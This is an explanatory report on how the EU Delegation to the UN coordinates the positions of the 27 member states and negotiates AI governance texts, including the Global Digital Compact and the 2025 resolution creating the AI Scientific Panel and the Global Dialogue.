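# The EU Delegation to the UN and AI governance negotiations

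## Who speaks for the EU at the UN, and how 27 governments agree on a position

The European Union (EU) is an observer at the United Nations (UN), so it may speak but not vote. Its diplomatic missions to the UN are called EU Delegations, and the two that matter most for artificial intelligence (AI) are in New York and Geneva. Their diplomats bring the 27 EU governments to a common position, present it in speeches and written submissions, and negotiate the wording of UN texts.

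In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI. In August 2025 they created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 experts assess existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and other participants.

Above all, the EU has pressed for a human rights-based approach to technology and for multistakeholder talks on AI. A human rights-based approach uses existing international human rights law as the standard for designing, using and governing technology. EU diplomats in Geneva repeated the request for this approach to AI systems in February 2025, in *HRC 33rd Advisory Committee* (2025), published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, which runs the Delegations. In multistakeholder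 talks, companies, civil society, academics and engineers take part alongside governments, whereas in an intergovernmental process only states negotiate and decide.

Other governments have practical reasons to care about the EU's position. Its members hold 27 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state has a seat. They also pay 22.3% of the UN's regular budget, according to the EEAS's *The European Union at the United Nations*, and together with the EU itself provide almost a third of voluntary contributions to UN agencies.

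### What an observer may do

Until the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, the country holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency spoke for the EU abroad. The treaty gave that job to EU officials, but the EU was only an observer at the UN. A first attempt to improve their position in the General Assembly failed and caused "much embarrassment and political turmoil in the EU", according to *In quest of a single European Union voice* (Blavoukos, Bourantonis and Galariotis, 2017). The second attempt succeeded on 3 May 2011, with 180 votes in favour, none against, and Syria and Zimbabwe abstaining, according to the United Nations.

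The result was resolution 65/276, the UN General Assembly's *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011). Under it, EU representatives may:

- speak among the representatives of major groups of states, while other observers wait until the member states have finished;
- join the general debate each September;
- send papers that the UN circulates directly as official documents;
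- present proposals and amendments orally, which go to a vote only if a member state asks for one;
- reply once per agenda item to remarks about EU positions.

EU representatives sit with the observers and may not vote, co-sponsor draft resolutions or put forward candidates. According to a 2017 handbook on the Assembly from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the EU also cannot call for a vote or raise a point of order, and nobody can table a draft in its name. However, the handbook includes the EU, along with the Holy See and the State of Palestine, among those who can attend even the most restricted closed meetings, which exclude nearly all observers.

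Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, called the resolution a major breakthrough in a forum where national sovereignty still dominates. That seems fair, and in AI talks the rights the EU still lacks have limited it less than one might expect. The President of the General Assembly, rather than a group of sponsoring countries, submitted the 2025 draft on the Panel and the Dialogue (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025), so the bar on EU co-sponsorship made little difference.

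Non-governmental participants have a much weaker position. In the 2011 resolution, the Assembly's members reaffirmed that it is an intergovernmental body. According to the Swiss handbook, civil society representatives may speak in a formal plenary meeting only if a resolution or decision provides for it, and in an informal meeting only if the chair gives them the floor. The EU therefore has to persuade states to accept any multistakeholder arrangements it asks for, in meetings that states control.

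### From Brussels to the speech

The EU may speak at the UN on condition that its representatives present positions the member states have already agreed. Each summer the Council of the EU, in which national ministers sit, adopts broad priorities for the coming Assembly session. National officials prepare the Council's decisions in working parties, including one on the UN. Above these sits Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. The priorities are very general. None of the four headings for the session that began in September 2026 mentions AI, so diplomats have to settle the detailed position elsewhere. According to the EEAS, the New York Delegation's reports inform the political agenda in Brussels, and Brussels sets the framework for the Delegation's work.

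Speeches are drafted mostly through what EU diplomats call local coordination, in which the Delegation and the 27 national missions in the same city work out a text. The Council of the EU set the ground rules in October 2011, in *EU Statements in multilateral organisations* (2011). The rules require timely consultation of the member states before a statement, and they say that the most sensitive matter, the division of powers between the EU and its members, must be handled internally and by consensus. If local coordination cannot solve a problem with the rules, the head of the Delegation refers it to the EEAS, which consults the European Commission (the EU's executive) and can take it to Coreper for a decision.

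The opening words of an EU speech follow a formula. A speaker says "on behalf of the European Union" when the subject is purely EU action, and names the EU and its Member States together when they share the position. On matters of national competence, the speaker represents the Member States alone. Britain, then still a member, had a long quarrel with the EU over who speaks for whom, which Bruxelles2's *End of the trench warfare between the British and the EU* (2011) likened to trench warfare. EU speeches on the Panel and the Dialogue have used the joint formula.

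Once the 27 have a text, other countries may align themselves with it, adding their names without having to negotiate it as members. Ten countries, all with votes in the Assembly, aligned themselves with the EEAS's *Explanation of vote* (2025) on a resolution about unilateral sanctions: six candidates for EU membership, including Ukraine and Moldova, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and San Marino.

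Sometimes the 27 governments do not agree. In September 2025 the Assembly took up cooperation between the UN and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian grouping that includes China and Russia. Denmark spoke for "26 EU Member States", all named in the EEAS's *EU Explanation of Vote* (2025). Hungary was not among them. Because it refused to join, the others could not speak as the EU, but they could still make a joint statement.

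### A documented approval: the Paris declaration

The papers from the EU's internal approval of one AI text are public. France and India, as co-chairs of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, prepared a declaration for participants to endorse. On 5 February Coreper decided to consult the governments by written procedure, meaning by email instead of in a meeting. In *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Council of the EU asked them whether they authorised the Commission to endorse the declaration on behalf of the Union. They had until noon the next day to answer yes or no.

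The Council extended the noon deadline twice, and the written procedure closed at 19.09 on 6 February with every government in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). Italy attached a reservation because it wanted to decide whether to join a planned "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" later, when more details were available.

The declaration was a summit text rather than a UN one, although participants used it to reaffirm their commitment to starting the Panel and the Dialogue (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The case is also an imperfect guide to negotiations in New York because the governments were approving a finished document, whereas a Delegation in a live negotiation has to react to new wording as it comes. It still gives some idea of the pace (under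 two days) and of what a government can do when it dislikes one item but does not want to block the rest.

### Why the speaker keeps changing

Several people besides the EU ambassador deliver EU positions on AI. In September 2025 Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, read the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU Statement* (2025) at the meeting that launched the Dialogue. In June 2026 Daphné Barbotte, a diplomat from the New York Delegation, delivered the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) to the Panel's co-chairs. Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, was the lead speaker at the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

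Much of this probably depends on rank and expertise. A high-level meeting calls for a minister, a staff diplomat can handle a briefing, and the Commission has the people who know EU technology law. The 2011 arrangements allow all of these speakers. EU officials speak by default, but the member states may ask one of their own to speak instead, and the arrangements name the country holding the presidency as the usual choice.

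Denmark spoke for the EU in August 2025, when the Assembly adopted the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue, for a more technical reason. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* lists that speech as an explanation of vote, a short speech in which a state says why it voted as it did or why it joined a consensus. The Swiss handbook reserves these speeches for member states. The Delegation has no vote, and under the 2011 arrangements EU officials step back where a forum's procedure prevents them from speaking. Denmark held the Council presidency at the time, as the Inter-Parliamentary Conference for the CFSP/CSDP's *Joint Statement of the Co-chairs* (2025) confirms.

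This is an inference from the rules, since neither Denmark nor the EEAS appears to have explained the choice publicly, but it is consistent with two other cases. Poland gave the EU's explanation of vote on sanctions in June 2025, during its presidency, and a year later Cyprus gave one on global health "as Presidency of the Council of the EU", in the EEAS's *EU Explanation of Vote* (2026). Denmark's role is therefore not a sign that the Delegation had lost control of the file.

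### The two ambassadors and their territories

Stavros Lambrinidis has headed the New York Delegation since 1 January 2024, and much of his earlier work is relevant to AI talks. According to the EEAS, he was a member of the European Parliament from 2004 to 2011 and a vice-president of its civil liberties committee. He also drafted the Parliament's 2009 recommendation on security and fundamental freedoms on the internet. After serving as Greek foreign minister, he was the EU's Special Representative for Human Rights from 2012 to 2019, then EU ambassador to the United States for almost five years.

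In New York, Lambrinidis has spoken about the Compact and also about a less familiar part of the EU's AI work, policing. In *Remarks by Ambassador Lambrinidis at UN Side Event*, from late 2024, he announced €6.5 million for the second phases of two projects on new technology in law enforcement and counter-terrorism. UN bodies run both projects with Interpol, the international police organisation, and the new money brought EU support to €12 million since 2022. Lambrinidis tied the funding to safeguards for fundamental rights and presented the EU's AI Act as an example of the rules that police tools need. The sums are small, but they give the EU some influence over how police forces outside Europe learn to use AI, without needing a vote in the Assembly.

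Deike Potzel took over in Geneva on 9 September 2025, according to UN Geneva's *Permanent Delegation of the European Union to the United Nations Office*. Potzel is a career German diplomat who, according to the EEAS, previously ran the foreign ministry's department for crisis prevention and humanitarian assistance and was ambassador to Ireland. Both ambassadors were still in post at the start of December 2026. Lambrinidis spoke in the Security Council as head of the Delegation on 30 October, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), and the EEAS still listed him in late November.

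The future of the EEAS, the service they work for, is less settled. In September 2026 Germany proposed moving much of it into the Commission. Wax reported in *Kallas wehrt deutschen Plan zur Auflösung des EAD ab* that most foreign ministers met the idea with confusion or indifference, and that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, openly fought it.

Diplomats in New York negotiate the General Assembly's texts, including the Compact and the 2025 resolution. Those in Geneva cover the Human Rights Council, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms and digital technology. They also cover the UN's trade and development body, which hosts the secretariat of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The split blurs for AI, since diplomats in New York designed the Dialogue but its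 first session took place in Geneva.

### How a UN text comes about

When the Assembly wants its members to negotiate an agreement of this kind, its President appoints co-facilitators, usually two ambassadors, to run the talks and draft the text. EU countries have repeatedly supplied one of them. Sweden co-facilitated the Compact with Zambia, and Spain co-facilitated the 2025 resolution with Costa Rica. A co-facilitator has to be neutral and look for wording that all 193 members can accept, but an EU country in this role is still one of the 27 the EU is negotiating for. The EU therefore has a chair who understands its concerns but can't openly argue for them.

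The co-facilitators begin with a zero draft, the first text of the negotiation, and issue numbered revisions (rev1, rev2 and so on) after each round of comments. The 2025 talks began in January and had reached rev4 by 17 July, according to *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) from CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy. Between revisions, delegations may work from a compilation text, which shows in square brackets who wants to add, delete or replace which words. At this stage the EU, although an observer, bargains much as UN member states do. The Swiss handbook's example of a compilation text, an invented resolution on chocolate, shows the EU in the brackets beside them.

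When negotiators cannot agree on new wording, they often fall back on "agreed language", meaning phrases from earlier resolutions. Language that the Assembly adopted by consensus carries more weight than language it adopted by a vote. The EU fights over single words in a non-binding text partly because the wording adopted this year is likely to be the starting point of the next negotiation.

Near the end of negotiations, the text goes through a silence procedure, in which it counts as agreed unless a member state objects before a deadline. Only member states can object, so the EU needs one of its 27 governments to do so on its behalf. If a state objects, the President of the General Assembly informs the membership and may send the draft back to the co-facilitators for more consultations, after which a revised text can go through another round. The Assembly's *Procedure for decision via silence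 procedure* (2020) sets out these steps for decisions taken without a meeting. If no state objects, the text goes to the Assembly for formal adoption.

Outsiders can follow only part of this process. The EEAS publishes the speeches, and the Assembly's President has posted drafts online, including rev5 and the final version of the 2025 text in the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). But much of the bargaining takes place in what diplomats call "informal informals", meetings that have no interpreters and leave no records. The coordination among the 27 is just as hard to see. *Actors and Mechanisms of EU Coordination at the UN*, an article from 2009, called it "a kind of black box", and although the Lisbon Treaty has since changed who speaks, the meetings are still private. Anyone can check whether the EU got its wording by comparing its speech with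 the adopted paragraph, but it is much harder to find out which of the 27 wanted that wording, who gave way, or what they received in exchange.

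## The Global Digital Compact, 2023 to 2024

The Compact's aims include connecting people to the internet and strengthening the international governance of AI. The UN's members adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on international cooperation.

Sweden and Rwanda became co-facilitators in October 2022, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a page from an observatory of digital policy. Zambia later took Rwanda's place. The drafts followed in 2024:

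- April: states discussed the zero draft;
- 15 May: rev1, according to EuroDIG (2024), a European forum on internet governance;
- 26 June: rev2, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024);
- 11 July: rev3, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), which went under silence procedure the next day;
- late August: rev4.

### What the EU wanted before there was a draft

Early in the process, at a UN meeting on 8 May 2023, EU diplomats proposed four human rights commitments for the Compact in a speech published by the EEAS. The first was a human rights-based approach to technology from design to use, including in the setting of technical standards. The second covered safety from online abuse, hate speech and disinformation. The third addressed mass surveillance, internet shutdowns and online censorship, and was probably the hardest for many governments to accept because states themselves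 do these things. The fourth was equal access for women and girls.

By December 2023 EU diplomats were applying the same approach to AI in more detail. According to the EEAS, they asked for due diligence and human rights safeguards covering public authorities as well as companies, and for policies to ensure that AI complements human labour instead of replacing it.

On 12 February 2024 Lambrinidis listed seven priorities in New York. Eight countries outside the EU aligned themselves with the speech, which the EEAS published. In short, he wanted the Compact to:

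1. set out a human rights-based vision of technology, and include an OHCHR mechanism to advise on it;
2. close digital divides through secure connections, skills and investment;
3. use technology for sustainable development, including health, education and the climate;
4. protect people, especially children, from harm;
5. promote trustworthy AI;
6. support an open internet, with the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's yearly multistakeholder meeting on how the internet is run, as the key global platform;
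7. show the UN's value in bringing governments together with academia, the media, engineers and civil society.

On AI, Lambrinidis called for international cooperation based on trust, transparency and accountability, in line with existing UNESCO and OECD texts. He wanted the Compact to advocate "a risk-based, human rights-based approach to AI's lifecycle", with balanced regulation that would foster innovation and sustainable development. A risk-based law puts stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. He gave the EU AI Act as an example. He also wanted action on privacy violations, discrimination and bias, and threats to democracy and reliable information. National and regional regulators would help address these problems, and the UN would promote harmonised approaches to AI and data regulation.

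The AI Act was the only EU law on the list, and it did not enter into force until that August. Lambrinidis praised the interim report of the Secretary-General's AI advisory body but did not ask for any new UN body on AI. The EU's priorities did not include the scientific panel, the yearly dialogue or the AI fund, so it mostly reacted to others' proposals on them.

### The overlap with an older summit

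The UN already had a framework for digital cooperation. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, had set goals and led to the creation of the IGF. States were due to review the framework in 2025, a year after adopting the Compact.

EU diplomats in Geneva raised the overlap on 17 April 2024 at the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the UN body that follows up on the summit. In their statement, *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (European Union, 2024), they welcomed the zero draft's links to WSIS but objected to its many new entities and processes. They said that, as a general principle, the EU does not support any that "duplicate or erode existing ones". They wanted the IGF, the WSIS Forum and the CSTD to handle follow-up. They were open to discussing a scientific panel and considered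 the AI proposals ambitious, but asked what these would add, whether they were feasible and who would pay.

The concern was about access as well as money, because companies, engineers and civil society have a firm place in the IGF that they lack in the General Assembly. Few governments would have disagreed with the principle of avoiding duplication. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) lists the EU, the United States, Russia, India and the G77 and China among those who wanted to build on existing institutions, avoid duplication or improve coordination. They differed over which new proposals counted as duplicates.

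### The reply to rev2

Lambrinidis spoke again on 1 July 2024, five days after rev2 came out. He said the 27 governments had not yet reached a position on it, but he could already name some things the EU would need in the final text. According to the EEAS, he regretted the weakening of the human rights references and gave one example, OHCHR's planned Digital Human Rights Advisory Service. The service would let governments, companies and others ask how human rights law applies to a technology.

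Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) shows how support for the service shrank over three drafts. In the zero draft, states would have requested a proposal to establish it. In rev1, they would have supported the Secretary-General's call for it. In rev2, they would only "take note" of OHCHR's efforts, including the creation of the service "within existing resources". Taking note is neutral in UN language, and "within existing resources" meant that states were promising no new money.

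Lambrinidis was right on this point. The rest of the human rights language had become weaker in some respects and stronger in others. The zero draft reproduced by Digital Watch had a principle headed "Human rights-based", close to the EU's own phrase, which rev2 shortened to "Human rights". But the zero draft required only that rights be protected online, while rev2 required that they also be respected and promoted. Rev2 also added a commitment not to restrict the flow of information in breach of international law.

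His firmest language was about who would govern. He said the EU "would not be able to support" what he called "centralized multilateral structures that marginalise the multi-stakeholder approach". He didn't say which proposals he meant. Two likely candidates are a new UN office for digital technology and the dialogue on AI, which in rev2 was a meeting of member states to which everyone else would supply "inputs".

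Lambrinidis was just as firm on data governance, the rules for collecting, sharing and using data. Under Rev2, the CSTD would hold a multistakeholder dialogue on basic principles, and the President of the General Assembly would then appoint two co-facilitators to start deliberations on international arrangements. Lambrinidis welcomed the link to the CSTD but said, without giving a detailed reason, that the EU could not support an intergovernmental framework. The EU already has strict data protection law, so it may have expected to lose more than it gained from a global negotiation.

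Lambrinidis openly doubted the proposed AI fund, which was meant to help developing countries build and use AI. He said the EU still did not understand what the fund would add, and that it would "divert already scarce financial resources from existing instruments". The co-facilitators had by then removed the fund's initial amount from the draft. On the scientific panel, he said only that the EU looked forward to discussing it in more detail.

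He called it a panel on "AI and emerging technologies", although in rev2 it covered AI alone. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassadorial-level GDC meeting on rev2* has the same outdated name, and its passages on the IGF and the CSTD match the EU speech almost word for word. The Danish and EU diplomats evidently worked from a common text, part of which probably predated rev2.

### Why others disagreed

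The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates with China, wanted more from the UN. In the February consultations, it asked for the UN to take a leading role in AI governance, with all countries taking part equally. It also wanted international data rules that reflected every country's interests, cooperation to prevent monopolies, and the transfer of technology and knowledge to developing countries. Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic identified the underlying problem as the lack of a multilateral framework for deciding how to develop advanced technologies and distribute their benefits.

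*Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026), from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, lists the main AI initiatives outside the Compact, including principles from the G7 and those of the OECD, to which 47 countries adhere. European governments helped write these principles but most developing countries had no say, which is a good argument against relying on what already exists. The foundation also notes that 2.6 billion people were offline when the Compact was conceived, and that African users paid more than three times the world average for mobile data.

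On funding, the EU answered that its members already gave large amounts of aid, with a growing share for digital infrastructure. The disagreement over the fund therefore depended on whether it would raise new money or redirect existing money. In July 2024 nobody could show which it would do, because rev2 left the search for contributors until after the fund had been requested.

Russia shared the EU's doubts about new institutions, but for different reasons. In February its diplomats disputed that supranational bodies were urgently needed to regulate AI. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that Russia presents such positions as a defence of sovereignty but wants to avoid international scrutiny of its censorship and surveillance. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), Russia tried to amend the Pact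 for the Future at the opening of the summit that adopted it. Russia and Argentina then dissociated themselves from the Compact. Bologa took Argentina's decision as a sign of wider unease in the Global South about global frameworks, but one country's decision is weak evidence for that, and the G77 had been asking for a stronger UN role.

Many civil society groups thought the human rights language was too weak. Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and dozens of others signed Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) in July. They complained that the paragraph on surveillance and encryption referred only to "international law" and did not commit states to refrain from mass surveillance. They also objected to the removal of a reference to gender equality from the AI chapter. Like the EU, they wanted more support for OHCHR's advisory service.

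They also complained about the process. The Compact invited them to endorse a text that only states had negotiated, and further work was moving to New York, where civil society has restricted access to the UN.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, replied to a critical letter from prominent engineers by supporting the Compact as a multilateral agreement. According to Bot Populi, the coalition believed the existing governance arrangements had allowed large technology companies to entrench themselves on a once-open internet. This criticism is awkward for the EU because a meeting open to everyone can still favour those with the most money and staff. Lambrinidis asked for action on concentrated market power, but not for limits on the companies' role in multistakeholder talks.

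### The broken silence

The co-facilitators put rev3 under silence procedure on Friday 12 July, giving states until 15.00 the following Tuesday to object, according to *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) by ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. More than ten states objected.

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, named the EU, the United States, Russia and the G77 among the objectors in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024). If he is right, at least one member state must have objected on the EU's behalf. His account is a newsletter rather than a UN record, and he dates the objections to 17 July, a day after the deadline. But the Western complaints he describes, about new institutions, data governance and weak support for the IGF, closely match Lambrinidis's speech.

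Veni Markovski of ICANN told a mailing list which paragraphs on internet governance had drawn objections, but not who had objected. The paragraphs covered the IGF's role and funding, WSIS's role in follow-up, and internet shutdowns. States renegotiated the disputed passages among themselves. An unofficial copy of rev4 became public on 28 August. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by DNSRF, a research group that studies the domain name system, found that the draft left the IGF mostly unharmed.

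Rev4 weakened the wording on internet shutdowns. Rev3 had required any restriction on internet access to meet the tests of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination, while rev4 required only that restrictions follow national legislation that complied with international law. This was a loss for the EU, which had asked for action against shutdowns since May 2023.

### What states agreed, and what happened next

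States returned to several of these disputes in the WSIS review, which ended on 17 December 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). The last column below includes the review's results.

| Subject | What the EU asked in July 2024 | Rev2 | Adopted Compact | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | A text rooted in human rights law, with stronger references | Para 8(c): "anchored in international law, including international human rights law" | Para 8(c) keeps this wording; para 23(b) adds "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms", also in rev2 | The 2025 review applied tests of legality, necessity and proportionality to surveillance |
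| OHCHR advisory service | Stronger support | Para 24: states "take note" of work on it "within existing resources" | Para 24: advice "upon request", with voluntary funding | The 2025 review noted OHCHR's advice without naming the service |
| IGF | Recognition as the key platform, with a role in follow-up | Para 27: "central role"; para 70: "key role" in follow-up | Para 28: "primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussion of Internet governance issues" | Permanent UN forum since December 2025 |
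| Data governance | No intergovernmental framework | Para 47: CSTD dialogue, then deliberations under two co-facilitators | Para 48: "comprehensive and inclusive multi-stakeholder dialogue on data governance at all levels" | A CSTD working group was still preparing its report in September 2026 |
| AI fund | Proof that it would add anything | Para 62: Secretary-General to establish a global fund | Para 63: "innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building" | The Secretary-General called for a $3 billion fund in February 2026 |
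| Scientific panel | More discussion | Para 54(a): "impact and risk assessments" and annual reports | Para 56(a): "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" | Created in August 2025 |

The EU was better at blocking proposals than at adding its own. It had objected to the fund and to an intergovernmental data framework, and neither survived in the form it opposed. It had asked for stronger support for OHCHR and got little. Consensus rules favour this result, because a large group can hold up a text more easily than it can persuade everyone else to add to it. The EU's share of the credit is unclear, since other governments had also objected to rev3.

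Bologa called the inclusion of human rights law as a core principle a victory for the Western approach. The principle had been in the text since the zero draft, so keeping it was mainly a successful defence. CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* treated the mere mention of OHCHR's service as an innovation, despite the limits on funding. Voluntary funding is at least better than the wording in rev2, since governments that want the service can pay for it.

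The text on the AI dialogue also moved towards the EU's position. Rev2 described a meeting of member states that would hear from others. The adopted paragraph 56 describes a dialogue "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", which gave the EU agreed language to use in the next negotiation.

In the WSIS review, the EU asked for a permanent IGF with a stable mandate and funding, according to the EEAS. It got the permanent forum, but the funding is less certain. States promised appropriate staffing and resources under normal UN budget procedures, and invited the Secretary-General to propose how to fund the forum sustainably. The EU's proposed "Multistakeholder Governance Labs" within the IGF, where participants would study the effects of new technologies, are not in the outcome's section on the forum. The EU also wanted a stronger role for OHCHR, but the review was a step backwards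 on the advisory service. However, its new language on surveillance filled a gap in the Compact that civil society had criticised.

IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established* reported that the CSTD had set up a data governance working group with 27 state and 27 non-state members. This format is much closer to the EU's model than an Assembly negotiation would have been. The group held its seventh meeting on 8 and 9 September 2026, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It must give the Assembly a progress report during the session that began that month. The report may include recommendations for international data arrangements, so states could still negotiate the subject again.

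The proposal for an AI fund has also returned. In paragraph 63, reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, states asked for financing options "complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms", which partly addressed the EU's concern about diverted money. Secretary-General António Guterres delivered the options in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025) describes their aim as a minimum level of AI capacity in every country. Guterres then announced consultations on a "Global Fund for AI Capacity Development", according to the United Nations.

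In the WSIS review, states chose a cheaper approach, asking UN agencies to set up an AI fellowship for government officials using existing capacities. Two months later, in New Delhi, Guterres again called for a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026) reported. According to the United Nations, he described the $3 billion target as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. The Compact asks only for voluntary financing, so it does not oblige EU governments to contribute.

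## The 2025 resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue

In the Compact, states decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue but did not decide who would choose the Panel's members or whether the Dialogue would end in an agreed text. In November 2024 Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, asked Spain's ambassador, Héctor José Gómez Hernández, and Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, to lead talks on these questions, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

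Speaking for the EU in August 2025, Denmark's representative told the Assembly that the EU's two priorities "since the beginning" had been the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's multistakeholder character. The speech, recorded in an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), is the main public evidence of what the EU wanted. No EU statement or written submission from the negotiating rounds appears to be public. According to the EEAS, EU diplomats called for more scientific evidence on AI and for governance that respects rights at the UN's Economic and Social Council in May 2025, but that meeting was about AI and development, not the draft resolution.

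The talks were mostly closed to outsiders. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve meetings with member states between January and June 2025 and two with everyone else, a consultation in February and an information session in April. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, complained that those two lasted only a couple of hours each.

### What the G77 and China wanted

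In February, the G77 and China proposed a different model, a Panel built like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). Government representatives would form its plenary, member states would elect its bureau, and independent scientists would do the research in working groups. The Panel could also commission new studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries.

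One proposal divided the Dialogue into two tracks. In the first, governments would discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards. In the second, academics, companies and civil society would discuss technical and ethical questions.

On 28 February the co-facilitators issued the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summed up the first consultations. They suggested that a selection committee oversee the choice of experts and that the Dialogue's two tracks be "connected", which was closer to the EU's aims. The G77 rejected both ideas on 14 March.

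The G77 argued that the Panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. This argument has some merit, because governments are more likely to use findings from a body they helped to set up, and the IPCC is a serious precedent. An open competition on merit alone could also favour the few countries where most AI researchers work. However, governments with a seat in the plenary could delay or soften findings they disliked, a particular problem in a field that changes within months.

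### Who chooses the 40 experts

The co-facilitators' zero draft of 19 March divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint a 20-person Expert Committee to oversee all the Panel's work, and the Assembly would elect a 40-person Advisory Committee to contribute to it, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

Few outside groups supported the elected advisory committee. Access Now, Global Partners Digital and five other organisations signed ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter warning that the committee could "mediate or neutralise" the Panel's findings. They wanted safeguards against state dominance and corporate capture. The CCIA, a technology trade association, also asked for protection from political interference but wanted industry representatives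 on the Panel. The signatories and the CCIA shared the EU's stated aim of independence, but they disagreed about whom the Panel should be independent from.

Rev1, issued on 15 May, proposed a single Panel of 40 members and an Independent Appointment Committee to choose them. States would elect half of the committee's 20 members and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Rev1 also gave the G77 a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, elect the states' half of the committee and discuss the Panel's work.

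Less than three weeks later, on 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated rev2, which dropped both the committee and the Plenary and contained what they called "bridging proposals" on the disputed points. Under the new arrangement, which remained in the final resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints.

*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by Global Partners Digital, called rev2 "a clear regression" because it made appointments more state-centred. This criticism is only partly convincing, because although states gained the final decision on the members, they lost the Plenary and their half of the appointment committee. Rev2 also described the Secretary-General's recommendation as a "closed list", which presumably meant that the Assembly could accept or reject it only as a whole. Rev3 omitted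 the word "closed", which made this less clear.

### The safeguards, draft by draft

The table below compares rev2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* with rev3, rev4 and the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted under the same title in 2025.

| Clause | Rev2 (4 June) | Rev3 (24 June) | Rev4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
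|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of candidates' interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Limit of two members | None | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality or affiliation |
| "Due consideration" for nominations | From member states and others | From member states and others | No such clause | From member states only |
| Planned outcome on AI governance | A chapter in the Compact's review | A resolution | A declaration that non-governmental participants could endorse | Consultations among states on "common understandings" |

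The disclosure rules became stronger during the negotiations. In the zero draft, as the CCIA reproduced it, candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal interests when nominated. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories wanted that duty to continue after appointment. Rev2 made it continue but also made it voluntary, and from rev3 on it was continuing and compulsory. However, states did not require the UN to publish the declarations, and did not say what should happen if a member has a conflict of interest.

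The cap on members by nationality prevents the United States or China from filling the Panel with its many AI researchers, and the cap by affiliation prevents a single company or university from doing so. Rahimi-Midani thought the combined rule might exclude very good candidates, especially those with two nationalities. At the resolution's adoption, the British delegation said the nationality cap served only geographical balance and did not create "country slots" or give any government a role in designating members.

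The clause on nominations matters most for the Panel's independence. Rev2 and rev3 required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and from others, so a university's candidate had the same formal standing as a government's. Rev4 replaced this requirement with wording about candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. The adopted text keeps the rev4 wording and adds due consideration for nominations from member states only. The Secretary-General does not have to choose a government's candidate, but a candidate without government backing is in a weaker position than under any of the three preceding drafts.

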